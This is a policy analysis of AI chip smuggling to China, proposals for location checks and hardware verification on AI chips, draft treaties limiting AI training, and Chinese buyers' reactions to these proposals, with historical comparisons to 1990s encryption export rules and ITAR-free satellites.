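Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) used a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for uncertain quantities, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. The paper also reports 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s, but describes this data as patchy and probably unreliable.

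A smuggled chip must leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates each step separately.

The first step was to add up the public allegations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents (computing power expressed as a number of H100s). Allegations about Super Micro and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, account for about nine-tenths of that. The Megaspeed figure is inferred from missing equipment. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has shown that the other 50,000 went to China.

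The analysts then lowered the total to account for false or overstated allegations and raised it for undetected smuggling. They assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion, that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of all smuggled chips, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. This assumption affects the diversion estimate more than any other. If 100,000 smuggled chips have been found, the total is a million at a 10% detection rate and 125,000 at an 80% rate.

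In the second step, the analysts multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. Averaging the two sets of simulations gave a narrower range than either, though Epoch AI acknowledges that this is partly an effect of the averaging itself.

Trade records offer a rough check on these simulations. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in how customs offices classify goods. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted 50 individual shipments that went to Hong Kong or mainland China through Vietnam, India and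 Malaysia.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Computing power smuggled up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Servers smuggled through Malaysia, 2024–25 | More than $3 billion | Not given |
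| C4ADS, September 2026 | Shipments visible in trade records, 2023–25 | $13.4 million | A minimum |

Epoch AI's central figure of 660,000 is about a third of China's total computing power at the time, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's description of diversion as "a drop in the bucket". Some supporters, however, overstate the evidence. GeoComply cites CNAS for the claim that smuggled chips provide up to 30% of China's capacity for running AI models and up to 40% of its training capacity. Those are the upper ends of CNAS's ranges for 2024, and the medians are 6% and 10%.

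### The covered chips are the ones worth smuggling

Supporters see little point in putting a tracker on a chip that nobody smuggles. Restricted Nvidia chips, by contrast, can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. One dealer's order of about 2,000 chips, worth some $50 million at the manufacturer's price, sold for $103 million.

The premium is good evidence that these buyers had no satisfactory alternative, since few would pay double for a smuggled Nvidia chip if they could get a Chinese one that did the job. CNAS adds that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China with known training hardware, only two used Chinese chips, though that count stops in early 2025. This argument depends on substitutes staying poor. If Chinese chips became good and plentiful, the premium would shrink and a rule that covers only American chips would control fewer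 of the chips that matter.

### Catching some smugglers is better than catching none

In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) argues that location checks make evasion "more difficult, more expensive, and more likely to be detected", even if perfect security is impossible. Cotton and Huizenga likewise told Lutnick that "no tool is foolproof".

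A location check could recover a shipment, and CNAS points out that it would also show which devices had gone missing and which exporters and later owners had handled them. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case kept ordering servers in 2024 and 2025. If its first batch had failed a check, the manufacturer would have had a reason to stop supplying it.

The government has few people to enforce export controls by hand. CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year for enforcement.

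Whatever happens to Chinese chips, officials would learn how much smuggling there is, at least among newly exported chips, and could stop relying on estimates whose upper end is more than five times the lower. But the effect on China's computing power would be smaller if smugglers' customers could easily switch to domestic chips. The argument also assumes that few honest buyers would switch away from the covered chips, as supporters generally expect.

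Location checks would also miss Chinese developers who rent chips abroad. In his opening statement at the December hearing, Tim Scott complained of smuggling and of remote access from China to chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Verification in exchange for easier exports

Supporters' most direct answer to the industry is that location checks would let officials approve more exports. According to CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, BIS now faces an "impossible choice" between broad restrictions that send buyers to Chinese suppliers and generous approvals that allow more chips to be diverted.

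The government has recently moved towards the restrictive option. Commerce said shipments of advanced chips to five countries would require licences, with an exception for companies headquartered in America, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. A location check could help a local company in one of those countries win a licence. Companies that qualify for the exception would not get this benefit.

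CNAS has proposed that BIS use the existing licensing process to require foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are not in China, as a condition of importing them. Cotton and Huizenga asked Lutnick to begin requiring technical measures against diversion before their bill passed, and predicted that such methods would "open new markets".

The bill does not guarantee licences in return for verification, so officials might instead discover more smuggling than they expected and tighten the rules. Some buyers may also refuse the terms. Huang told the senators that not all customers or countries would necessarily accept Fleet Intelligence, though he did not say how many would refuse. If officials did reward verification with licences, the argument would become stronger as Chinese chips improved, because a company that could not get a licence would have a better alternative to buy.

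### Substitutes are too scarce to replace American chips

Supporters also doubt that buyers who dislike tracking have an adequate alternative. CAIS Action Fund says that Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, whereas Chinese demand for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules, was about 1.8 million. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former American official, as saying that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

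On these figures, a Malaysian cloud company that rejected Nvidia might struggle to buy many Huawei chips. While Huawei's production is limited, each chip it sends to Malaysia is one fewer for a customer in China, so substitution abroad would move Chinese computing power out of the country without increasing the total.

This argument depends on Chinese production staying low, and the 200,000 figure dates from 2025. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least a few years, but thinks they can train on domestic ones at extra cost when Western chips are hard to get.

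Scarcity also weakens the argument about exports. CAIS Action Fund claims in the same document that Huawei has few chips to spare and that refused licences send buyers to Huawei. Huawei cannot supply many new buyers while its chips are scarce, so the two claims are compatible only over different periods. For now, a company that cannot get a licence may go without, but its unmet demand encourages Chinese manufacturers to expand, and in a few years they may have chips to sell. The same is true of a company that a tracking rule puts off, so scarcity may only delay the losses that the industry predicts.

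### Buyers who never wanted the covered chip

Even if the supporters are right about ordinary companies, the Chinese government could tell a national laboratory to build its computing cluster entirely from Huawei chips. No American tracking rule would affect that laboratory, although its work might worry American officials more than anything a smuggler's commercial customers do.

Supporters can reply that many state-backed buyers do want American chips. In the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official said that the arrested man, Lui, had allegedly sold the Chinese government hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of American AI technology. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts,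 and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

The Lui allegation is unproven, and 56 chips would fill only seven standard servers, so the evidence that such buyers exist is better than the evidence of how much they buy. There may also be fewer of them in future. After the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. If China extends that policy to better chips and enforces it against smuggled ones, there will be fewer state buyers for location checks to catch.

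If a laboratory has already settled on Huawei chips, the mandate does not reduce its computing power or lose Nvidia a sale. Such laboratories therefore limit what a partial mandate can achieve, but they don't show that it does harm. The limit matters much more to people who want to oversee all large-scale AI training, because they would need a way to monitor these laboratories too.

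## The case for covering every vendor

A laboratory that uses only Huawei chips matters little to a rule against smuggling, but it matters a good deal to a limit on AI training or an agreement between states not to build certain systems. People who want chips to support such limits and agreements argue that a mechanism on only some vendors' products is not enough, however well it works on each chip. They generally have in mind a future in which governments see advanced AI as roughly as dangerous as nuclear weapons and want proof that their rivals are holding back.

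### Why a partial rule cannot check a training limit

One group of researchers has proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. The design seals an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which sees the data going in and out and can sign statements about what the chip has done, such as how much computation went into training a model. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish "targeted" deployment, on a subset of chips that causes particular concern, from "comprehensive" deployment, on all new AI chips for data centres. The argument for the comprehensive version has four steps:

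1. A mechanism provides evidence only about the chip that carries it, whereas a training limit is a claim about all chips: nobody anywhere has trained a model above a certain size.
2. A developer who intends to break the limit has the strongest reason of anyone to use chips without a mechanism.
3. A rule that binds only American vendors works like a tax on them, which helps other vendors to sell more uncovered chips.
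4. A rule that binds every vendor solves both problems, but rival governments would have to agree to it.

The main difference from smuggling is that a developer hiding a training run can use any chips that together supply enough computing power, whereas a smuggler has to handle covered chips because Chinese buyers pay extra for those. Suppose that 95% of the world's AI chips carry a mechanism and that three companies plan to exceed the limit. If all three use the other 5%, checks on the covered chips will find no violation. They could also pool many weaker chips, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists among the evasions that export controls cannot detect by themselves.

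*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, makes a similar point about verification in general. An inspector has to establish that developers' declarations are true, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden cluster. A sensible cheat picks the weakest of these checks, so the chance of catching it is roughly the weakest check's chance of success. If the first three checks each catch 90% of violations and the search for hidden clusters catches 20%, the regime as a whole catches about 20%, and improving the first three would achieve very little.

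Targeted mechanisms still have some value, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If the mechanisms account for nearly all the work in a company's known data centres, and every model on the market matches a recorded training run, a large secret run becomes less likely. But this reasoning doesn't apply to models that a developer or an army keeps private.

Giving every vendor the same duty would address the industry's complaint about "tracking-free" rivals, because none could offer a way around it. Buyers who dislike monitoring might still buy fewer chips of any kind, but the rule would no longer favour one country's companies.

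### What the draft treaties count

The most detailed treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that believes AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, somewhat less than it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and requiring approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

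To enforce these limits, the treaty would move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. Owners would have to register the chips and give two weeks' notice before moving them. The definition depends on computing power and memory, so it covers chips from any vendor. The draft's examples include Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and machines from Nvidia and Google.

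Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a group that small is slow. At half its peak 8-bit speed, it would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, the banned level. On the same assumptions, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach that level in 28 hours. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if these are a small share of the total.

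Even a small share of the world's AI chips can be a large number. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. Using Epoch AI's data, they note that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. Those chips aren't necessarily hidden, but they could fill a hundred clusters of 10,000.

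Finding such clusters is hard. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. A group of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive appearance. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out if its owner is actively hiding it. A treaty covering every vendor would therefore still depend on searches for undeclared chips.

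Other proposals assume this problem has been solved. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for example, assumes that inspectors have already located the vast majority of AI chips, and says its checks on how those chips are used are only as good as that coverage.

### Three routes to every vendor

A universal mandate would require a governance mechanism on every advanced AI chip, whoever designs, makes or buys it. No single government can impose one worldwide, but there are three ways to get closer to that.

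| Route | Chips it would reach | Chips it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| One state's law for all AI chips sold in its market | New chips from any vendor who sells there, Huawei included | Chips sold in other countries, and chips already installed |
| A condition on manufacturing | New chips from any designer who uses a participating factory | Chips from factories outside the scheme, and chips already made |
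| An international agreement that includes China | New and existing chips in member states, above an agreed size | Hidden clusters, chips in non-member states, and any type the members exempt |

An American market rule would cover the GPUs in Virginia, which the Chip Security Act does not, but it would cover few Chinese chips because American data centres buy hardly any. The same law would do more in Malaysia, because a cloud company choosing between Nvidia and Huawei would face the same duty either way. It could avoid the mechanism only by building its data centre in another country.

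A manufacturing condition would require factories to refuse orders for AI chips that lack the mechanism. It could cover vendors far beyond one country because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use. But it would not cover the Ascend chips that SMIC, a Chinese foundry, makes for Huawei unless China took part.

Only the third route covers Chinese chips in Chinese data centres. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, monitors would track each new chip from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory where they could not feasibly do this would have to stop making AI chips. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories create an international agency that would receive reports directly from the hardware. Export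 controls would keep the best chips from states that refused to join.

Aarne and Petrie would register flexHEG chips, other chips that can do AI work, data centres, chip factories and some manufacturing equipment. They would also take a census of older chips and recall some to add the new hardware. They think gaming cards could probably remain exempt, because anyone who bought enough to matter would attract attention.

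The routes could follow one another. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, imagine governments first requiring secure hardware in certain foreign data centres as part of export controls, then extending the requirement after a serious incident convinces the major powers to cooperate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also presents export-control checks as a chance to test tools for later agreements. Someone who believes that coverage must eventually be universal can therefore support a partial mandate now. But if the industry is right that a first step would move buyers to Huawei, the later steps would have to cover more chips.

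### Whether China would agree

The plan depends on China's cooperation, and nothing so far suggests that Beijing would let foreigners inspect its chips. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They propose starting with milder steps, such as transparency measures, and point to Cold War precedents. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to inspect each other's former production sites for 13 years. Inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving the sites and, in some cases, X-ray them. Scher and colleagues concede that chips are harder to inspect because it is difficult to tell from the outside what a chip can do.

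Aarne and Petrie also ask whether two rival blocs would keep such an agreement. In their model, a bloc does not gain by cheating if doing so gives it at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race, victory is worth about 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power, and an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.

In a simplified calculation, the present balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. A bloc with a 75% chance of victory if it cheats expects 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, which is better than keeping the present balance. A 12% risk of catastrophe reduces this to 0.99, so cheating is no longer worthwhile. The result depends on what governments believe about the risk, and a government that thinks it is 2% would still cheat.

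Trust in the hardware is a separate problem. American officials would not rely on a mechanism built by Huawei, and Chinese officials would not rely on one built by Nvidia. Aarne and Petrie suggest either an open design that both sides develop together or two security processors in each device, one from each bloc. In the second design, the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. No company sells anything like this today.

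### The danger of a global control point

Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure would apply more strongly under a universal rule. If every vendor used the same design, a flaw could affect nearly all the world's AI chips at once. The people who controlled the rules could also misuse them, for instance to shut down a rival's data centres or a company they disliked.

Aarne and Petrie accept that a global regime would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main safeguard is to require several major states to sign any change to the rules. They would also keep the mechanism off personal devices and might guarantee that small clusters could always run. Another option is a verification-only system, which produces evidence but cannot stop a chip, so governments would have to deal with violations by other means, such as sanctions.

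If updates require several states' signatures, a state that secretly found a way around the rules could refuse to sign the update that fixed the flaw, and would then be the only state free to ignore the rules. Aarne and Petrie think this risk could make automatically enforced rules unacceptable to many important states. They think a verification-only agreement would probably be more stable, because the other side can abandon it as soon as it detects cheating.

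### Checking data centres instead of chips

Inspectors could also monitor the data centre and leave the chips as they are. Baker and colleagues describe devices that sample the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure how much power the chips use. Inspectors would compare these readings with the work the operator declared. This equipment could be added to existing data centres and would not depend on who made the chips, so Huawei would not have to change its products.

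Inspectors and cameras can monitor chips that have no built-in mechanism, which weakens the case for putting one on every chip. Scher and colleagues, who want the strictest coverage, would begin with this approach in monitored facilities because they think today's chips are not secure enough to report on themselves. They expect good on-chip mechanisms to take two to five years to develop. They think coverage must be universal, but that a mechanism inside the chip is only one way to achieve it.

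The off-chip devices are not ready either. Baker and colleagues say that many have yet to be built or tested against determined opponents. The devices would also be more intrusive than a location check, since China would have to allow monitoring equipment into its data centres. And they can only monitor buildings that inspectors know about, so they would not remove the need to search for hidden clusters.

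### The questions that divide the three positions

The industry, the supporters of a partial mandate and the advocates of universal coverage want different things, but much of their disagreement is about facts:

- Do buyers leave because of the mechanism itself, or because of price, supply and politics? The industry's case depends on the mechanism.
- How much more does it cost to train a model on Huawei's or other Chinese chips? The higher the cost, the more a partial rule can achieve.
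- Can developers do serious training on older, consumer or already installed GPUs? Even a rule for every vendor's new data-centre chips would miss these.
- Will photonic and analog chips become practical substitutes, and could a rule define them?
- Could chip factories enforce a mandate, and how much would that achieve without China's factories?
- What would a universal mandate cost, and who would pay?
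- How much control remains when some computing power is uncovered? A rule that catches half of all smuggling is useful, but a treaty that misses one large cluster may fail.

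## Do buyers leave because of the mechanism?

No law yet requires a tracking mechanism on AI chips, so no buyer has had to decide whether to refuse a chip because of such a law. The evidence comes from reactions to the proposal, which have been strongest in China, and from older cases in which American rules gave foreign customers a reason to distrust American products.

### China questions Nvidia about the H20

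The industry's best example is from the summer of 2025. The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April and lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the chip. According to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features on advanced chips sold abroad, and statements by unnamed American experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors.

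The lawmakers had made their call in the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced less than three months earlier. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) argues that location verification was the regulator's key reason for stepping in. A week before the summons, the White House's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips. China's Ministry of State Security had also just warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, and had suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips.

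Beijing had some grounds for concern. The United States had pushed Huawei's equipment out of its telephone networks on similar suspicions, without publishing proof of a backdoor. Chinese experts quoted in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) predicted that proven backdoors would severely damage Nvidia's business worldwide. American trade groups make a similar prediction about mandates.

But the regulator published no evidence that the H20 contained a tracker. It was reacting to something Congress might later require. In 2023, when no tracking bill existed, it had already ruled that Micron, an American maker of memory chips, had failed a cybersecurity review. Geopolitechs notes that some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and that other Chinese companies became wary of them too.

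### Pressure on Chinese companies

Chinese officials then sent out notices discouraging companies from using Nvidia's H20 chips, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). At meetings, officials asked companies why they needed Nvidia chips when they could buy from Chinese suppliers. Deccan Chronicle's *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases* adds that officials feared the documents Nvidia had requested for US government review could contain client data. GDN Online reported that some companies planned to cut their orders because of the officials' questions.

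The concern about paperwork matters for the Chip Security Act too. Pings, audits and attestations would all send information about foreign companies to Washington, so a government that objects to pings may object to the other two.

Pride and politics also played a part. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* cites a Financial Times report that the campaign intensified after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. One Chinese data-centre operator said that buying the H20 was not banned but had become "politically incorrect", according to a press report reposted in aggregoctt's *China tells Alibaba, ByteDance to justify purchases of Nvidia AI chips*.

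The companies themselves still wanted American chips. In September 2025, people who knew of purchasing talks said that Alibaba, ByteDance and others were still eager to buy from Nvidia because Huawei and other Chinese makers could not supply enough chips. Engineers at Chinese companies said that Nvidia's chips also performed better. BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* (2025) reported that buyers considered a planned successor to the H20 a good deal even at twice the price.

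Chinese buyers were less enthusiastic about the RTX6000D, another chip that Nvidia made for China, but their reasons were commercial. They thought it was expensive and found it slower than the RTX 5090, a gaming card that US rules bar from China but that grey-market dealers sold for less than half the price, according to Business Reporter's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms*. China's internet regulator then told companies to stop testing the chip and cancel their orders. Several had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025), so the reports disagree about how many sales the regulator's instruction prevented.

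The government also issued guidance that new data centres with any state funding should use only Chinese AI chips, according to a Reuters report on LexisNexis. The guidance would exclude American chips with or without a tracker.

### The H200 and the fall to "zero"

In January 2026 the argument moved to the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip with the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory. Early that month Beijing reportedly asked some companies to halt orders and was expected to require purchases of domestic chips, according to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*. On 15 January the United States made the chip easier to sell to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing licences with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth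 below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The licences capped shipments of a product to China at half of what American customers had received. They also required an independent American laboratory to test a sample of the chips before export, the Chinese buyer to screen people who used the chips remotely, and the exporter to list remote users with ties to China or seven other places. None of the conditions required the chips to report their location.

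By spring Nvidia had orders but had not shipped any H200s to China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) attributes this to contradictory rules. Washington required Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. Jensen Huang said, "In China, we have now dropped to zero."

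Sales later recovered somewhat. By July the United States had licensed more buyers, but deliveries remained negligible (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August the first chips arrived under Chinese import licences, but most of each company's American allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). AsiaOne reported in November that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

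Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) noted that the announcement came a day after Washington issued new export rules. Beijing was also still withholding approval for large imports, so either government's actions could explain the halt.

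### What explains each step

Fear of a mechanism, American restrictions and Beijing's wish for domestic chips all fit parts of this sequence.

| Step | Fear of a mechanism | American restrictions | Preference for Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia records no H20 sales to China, May to July 2025 | No sign of it | The main cause, since the ban covered most of the quarter | Little effect while the ban lasted |
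| Regulator summons Nvidia, July 2025 | The stated reason | Sales had only just become legal again | A likely second motive |
| Officials discourage H20 purchases, August 2025 | A stated reason, along with data in US paperwork | Lutnick's remark caused offence | Officials asked companies why they did not buy Chinese |
| Regulator tells companies to cancel RTX6000D orders, September 2025 | Part of the background | Export limits had made the chip a poor buy | The likeliest cause |
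| Beijing limits H200 imports, 2026 | Secondary at most | Conflicting conditions delayed the first shipments | The main reported reason |
| Nvidia stops H200 shipments, November 2026 | No sign of it | Possible, given the new rules | Possible, given the unapproved stock |

Beijing's differing treatment of training and running models is better evidence of its motives than its statements are. In July 2026, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but wanted them to put Chinese chips first for running finished models, AsiaOne reported. Chinese chips compete better at running models than at training them. If hidden tracking had been the main worry, Beijing would have had more reason to keep foreign chips away from training, where China's leading companies develop their most valuable models. Officials may have feared trackers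 but accepted the risk where they had no good alternative, which would mean that need outweighed the fear.

Prices also suggest that Chinese buyers had not lost interest. By the end of October 2026, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that the three companies had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. The card is less powerful and complies with export rules. Stan's *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026) reports that Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders. Customers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so the orders overstate demand. Still, the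 companies placed them more than a year after their own regulator had publicly accused Nvidia of possible backdoors.

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had also fallen far before anyone proposed the Chip Security Act. Nvidia claimed 95% in 2022, and analysts put its share at 66% in 2024, the year before the bill. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* gives 55% for 2025, with Chinese suppliers at 41%. The figures come from different counts, but they suggest that American export bans and Chinese support for local makers caused most of the decline.

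The summons supports a narrower version of the industry's argument. A bill that had not left committee gave a foreign regulator a public reason to question an American company, and an enacted law would give it a stronger one. By July 2026, however, Beijing was complaining that the Act and two other chip bills threatened global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China is also an unusual customer, because American officials want location checks mainly to find chips that have gone there. A Malaysian bank has much less reason to feel targeted by them.

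### Buyers in Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Europe

Outside China, a company that wants Huawei's Ascend chips faces another American rule. On 13 May 2025, BIS issued guidance that named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or made them in breach of US export controls, so anyone who bought or used them might violate General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in goods that one knows are connected with a violation. The Commerce Department first announced that using Ascends "anywhere in the world" violated the controls, but soon softened this to a warning about risk. China's commerce ministry replied that companies that helped enforce the American measure might break Chinese law.

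Malaysia is the best-known example of a planned purchase. About a week after the guidance, a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend units by 2026 as part of a national AI project. Her office withdrew the remarks within a day, and the trade ministry later described the project as a private company's initiative. American pressure is the obvious explanation for the withdrawal. Tracking did not feature in the plan or its withdrawal.

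In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered its older 910B chips, in the low thousands, to possible customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed any deals. Such small offers suggest that Huawei had few chips to spare, so a lack of foreign sales in 2025 is weak evidence that few buyers would have wanted them.

Large Gulf buyers have accepted American conditions to get American chips. Peng Xiao, the chief executive of the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, told the Financial Times in 2023 that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42 and the same number to the Saudi company Humain, provided both met strict security and reporting requirements. These requirements probably demand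 more of a buyer than a location ping would. But G42 and Humain could not have bought comparable chips elsewhere in such numbers, so their acceptance does not show whether they would stay with American chips if they had an alternative.

European worries about American control have centred on cloud services, because American law lets courts demand data that US companies hold abroad. Buyers who care about independence have still kept choosing Nvidia chips. Germany's Jülich research centre used about 24,000 of them to build the JUPITER supercomputer. The French AI company Mistral, which presents itself as a European alternative to American suppliers, chose them for its own data centre.

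No buyer in these regions appears to have said publicly that it chose an Ascend chip because of tracking. The predictions come from trade groups, and the closest thing to a first-hand account is Huang's statement to senators that some customers might refuse Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. Buyers may have kept quiet to avoid annoying the American officials who decide on their licences.

### Foreign encryption in the 1990s

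The encryption rules of the 1990s show how foreign suppliers can grow when the United States restricts its exports. For most of the decade, American companies could not freely export software with encryption keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days using spare time on about 120 workstations and two larger computers. American customers could use 128-bit keys, so foreign customers got a visibly worse product.

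Foreign companies offered strong encryption that American companies could not freely export. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong algorithms. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, estimated in 1996 that the export controls cost American companies at least a few hundred million dollars a year in lost sales.

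However, the number of products is weak evidence of market share. A US government study in 1996 found that American software still dominated world markets, since most customers bought a word processor or an email system for its other features. Nvidia is in a similar position today. Customers value its chips' speed and its CUDA software, and they would leave only if their dislike of tracking outweighed both.

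Encryption is a poor comparison for AI chips for two reasons. A few programmers could write a strong encryption product in months, but a rival accelerator takes years to design and needs scarce factory capacity, so foreign supply would grow much more slowly. The export rule also weakened the encryption product itself, which makes it more like selling deliberately slower chips such as the H20 than like adding a location check, which would not weaken the chip.

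Lotus Notes, an American office email system, is a better match for a mechanism that serves a foreign government. Its export version used a 64-bit key but encrypted 24 of the bits so that only the US National Security Agency could read them. The agency had to search 2⁴⁰ possible keys, while any other attacker had to search 2⁶⁴, almost 17 million times as many. Lotus announced this in 1996, but many customers did not notice until Swedish newspapers reported in 1997 that members of parliament and tax officials were using the system. The reports caused a scandal in Sweden, but Notes remained one of Europe's leading office systems. Its customers had years of documents and custom programs in it, much as Nvidia's customers have years of code in CUDA. Notes also gave the agency easier access to messages, which is far more intrusive than knowing which city a chip is in.

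### Satellites without American parts

The satellite industry offers a closer parallel to the "tracking-free" marketing that ITI expects from Chinese chipmakers. In 1999 Congress moved commercial satellites onto the list of munitions that fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Any satellite with a controlled American part then needed State Department approval for export, and in practice it could not be launched in China. The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, responded with an "ITAR-free" satellite that it said contained no controlled parts. From 2005 to 2012 Chinese rockets launched roughly half a dozen of these satellites, mostly for Asian operators.

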